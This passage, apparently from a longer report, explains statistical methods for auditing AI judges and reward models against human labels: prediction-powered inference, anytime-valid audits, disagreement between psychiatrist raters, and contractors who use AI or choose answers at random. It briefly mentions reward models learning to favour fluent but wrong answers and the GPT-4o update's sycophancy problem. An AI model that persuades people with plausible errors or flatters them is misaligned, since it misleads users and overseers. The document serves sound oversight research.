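$$\text{estimate} = \bar A_{\text{AI only}} - \big(\bar A_{\text{both}} - \bar Y_{\text{both}}\big)$$

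where A is the AI's label, Y is the human's, and a bar means an average. The first average covers the pairs with only an AI label, and the other two cover the pairs with both. Suppose the AI prefers a new policy's answers in 60% of 20,000 pairs. People also label 500 random pairs, on which the AI prefers the new policy 61% of the time and people do so 54% of the time. The AI is 7 points too generous, so the corrected win rate is 53%.

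If the pairs that people label are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased for any sample size, however inaccurate the AI judge is. A refined version, PPI++, gives the AI's labels less weight when they predict people's choices poorly. With a very large number of AI labels, the variance of its estimate is 1 − ρ² times that of an estimate from the human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of label. When people's choices split evenly, a judge that matches them 90% of the time has a correlation of 0.8, and 500 human labels combined with the judge's labels give the same precision as about 1,400 human labels alone. At 80% agreement, they give the same precision as about 780.

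Chen, Lu and colleagues tested much weaker judges on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted votes in three match-ups between Claude Opus 4 and another model. Their sensitivity plus specificity, which is 1 for guessing and 2 for a perfect judge, ranged from 1.14 to 1.46. With these judges, 500 human labels would be worth about 510 at the bottom of that range and about 640 at the top.

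Each match-up had between 414 and 494 votes. The researchers treated a random 10% as the human labels, hid the rest and repeated this 1,000 times. In the worst cases, 90% confidence intervals based on the AI labels alone never contained the true win rate. Intervals corrected with PPI++ contained it about 90% of the time, but they were 27 to 30 points wide. Intervals from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be 23 to 26 points wide by the standard formula, so the AI labels seem to have added no precision in this test.

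The method sometimes does worse than human labels alone when there are very few of those labels, according to a finding by Eyre and Madras cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). That paper introduces software that requires at least 15 human labels.

### Stopping an audit early

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the developer fixed the sample size in advance. Someone who checks the result after every batch and stops as soon as it looks good will be wrong more often than the stated 5%. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, published a method in November 2026 that allows such checks. For a 95% level, its guarantee is

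$$P\big(\mu \in C_n \text{ for all } n \ge 1\big) \;\ge\; 0.95$$

where μ is the true average of the human labels and C_n the interval after n items. The guarantee covers every interval in the sequence at once, so the developer can stop at any point.

The method tests each candidate value of μ with a series of imaginary bets against it. If the candidate is the true value, the bets are fair, so the chance that they ever multiply the initial stake by 20 is at most 5%. The interval contains every value for which the bets have not yet multiplied the stake by 20.

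It also decides which items people should label. An item's chance of an audit is higher when the AI judges' outputs leave more doubt about what a person would say, but it never falls below a set minimum. A simplified version of each item's contribution to the average is

$$f + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(Y - f)$$

where f is the human label that the system predicts from the AI outputs, π the chance of an audit, and R is 1 if the audit took place and 0 otherwise. Suppose the system confidently predicts 1 for 20 items, each with a 5% chance of an audit, but people would give them all 0. On average, 19 go unaudited and contribute 1 each. The audited one contributes 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. The total is zero, which is correct, even though a person saw only one of the 20. The minimum chance is what allows the method to catch confident errors.

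On Chatbot Arena data, the method needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative that Gao, Hu and colleagues tested. An ordinary 95% interval of that width takes about 380 labels if the sample size is fixed in advance. Being able to stop at any time therefore requires more labels, and a developer who can commit to a sample size may prefer the ordinary interval.

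The guarantee assumes that all items come from one unchanging source, so a developer would have to start a new audit whenever the policy changes. Like prediction-powered inference, the method estimates an average and does not identify which AI labels are wrong. It can show that a reward model has drifted, but it does not supply the labels needed to retrain the model. Both methods also treat human labels as correct.

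### Disagreement between raters

That last assumption is weakest where mistakes matter most. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 language-model answers to invented mental-health messages, using a shared, calibrated rubric with eight criteria. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all the variation in ratings comes from real differences between answers and near 0 if the raters hardly agree. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40.

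The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their differences were also consistent, with gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one described putting safety first, another emphasised keeping the person engaged, and the third focused on cultural context. Three raters are too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists.

Averaging can hide disagreement between raters. Suppose an answer urges someone to call an emergency line at once, and one psychiatrist gives it 5 while another gives it 1. The average is 3, the same as for a bland answer that both rate 3. A reward model trained on the averages would learn to score the two answers equally, although neither psychiatrist did.

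Disagreement between raters also limits how high an audit score can be. If two random raters pick the same answer in 62% of pairs, and all pairs are equally contentious, a reward model that always predicts the majority's choice will agree with a single rater only about 74% of the time. A score of 72% would then be close to the maximum. If raters agree 90% of the time, the limit is about 95%, and 72% would be poor. A fall from 72% to 67% might mean that the reward model has become less accurate, or that the policy's answers have become harder to tell apart, as may have happened with Anthropic's weekly models. Having a second person label about 360 of the pairs would measure agreement between raters to within 5 points and help distinguish these explanations.

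### Raters who prefer the wrong answer

An audit also cannot expose the earlier problem of wrong answers that persuade people. If the raters and the reward model both rate fluent mistakes highly, their agreement could rise from 72% to 80% while the share of correct answers falls. Prediction-powered inference would not help, because it corrects the AI's labels towards what people chose. Thumbs-up ratings from users had a similar weakness in the GPT-4o update.

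Developers can test for this by planting pairs where they know the more fluent answer is wrong. If raters choose wrongly in 20% of 200 such pairs, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. The test works only for questions with known answers, which may be easier than those where raters most need help. Asghari and colleagues suggest that an AI could explain why one answer is better and a person could check the explanation. This might help raters with difficult comparisons, but a persuasive explanation could mislead them too.

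### When the human labels come from an AI

A "human" label may not come from a person. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published two reports on the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. The first, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* by Cox (2026), described hundreds of contractors who read real users' prompts, summarise what each user wants, then rate and critique several answers. Anthropic confirmed to the site that it also uses human review to improve its models.

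Eight days later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors had lost their jobs for having an AI do this kind of work. One contractor said they saw people using AI "all the time". Another admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employs some of the contractors, said it bans language models and removes anyone it catches using them. A third contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, said they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

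These accounts come from a few anonymous contractors and some internal documents. They show that contamination happens, but not how common it is or whether it has affected any model. According to one internal document, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, so even a small percentage of them would be a lot of people.

Even a modest share of AI-supplied or random labels could make an audit misleading. Suppose the reward model's agreement with people falls from 72% to 67%, while an AI that agrees with the reward model 90% of the time starts supplying a fifth of the labels. The audit will measure agreement of 0.8 × 67 + 0.2 × 90 = 71.6%, which hides almost all of the fall. Random choices lower measured agreement instead. If 10% of the labels are random, a true agreement rate of 72% is measured as 69.8%, which could be mistaken for drift.

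Contamination would also partly close an anchored loop without the developer knowing. Some labels that looked new and human would repeat a model's existing preferences, and the reward model would train on them as if they were corrections.

Companies have only crude ways to catch raters who use AI. According to internal documents Cox obtained, reviewers may not use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. They look instead for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work finished too quickly. The first two signs appear only in written comments, so when a label is just a choice between two answers, a reviewer can check little beyond the time taken and the answers to planted questions.
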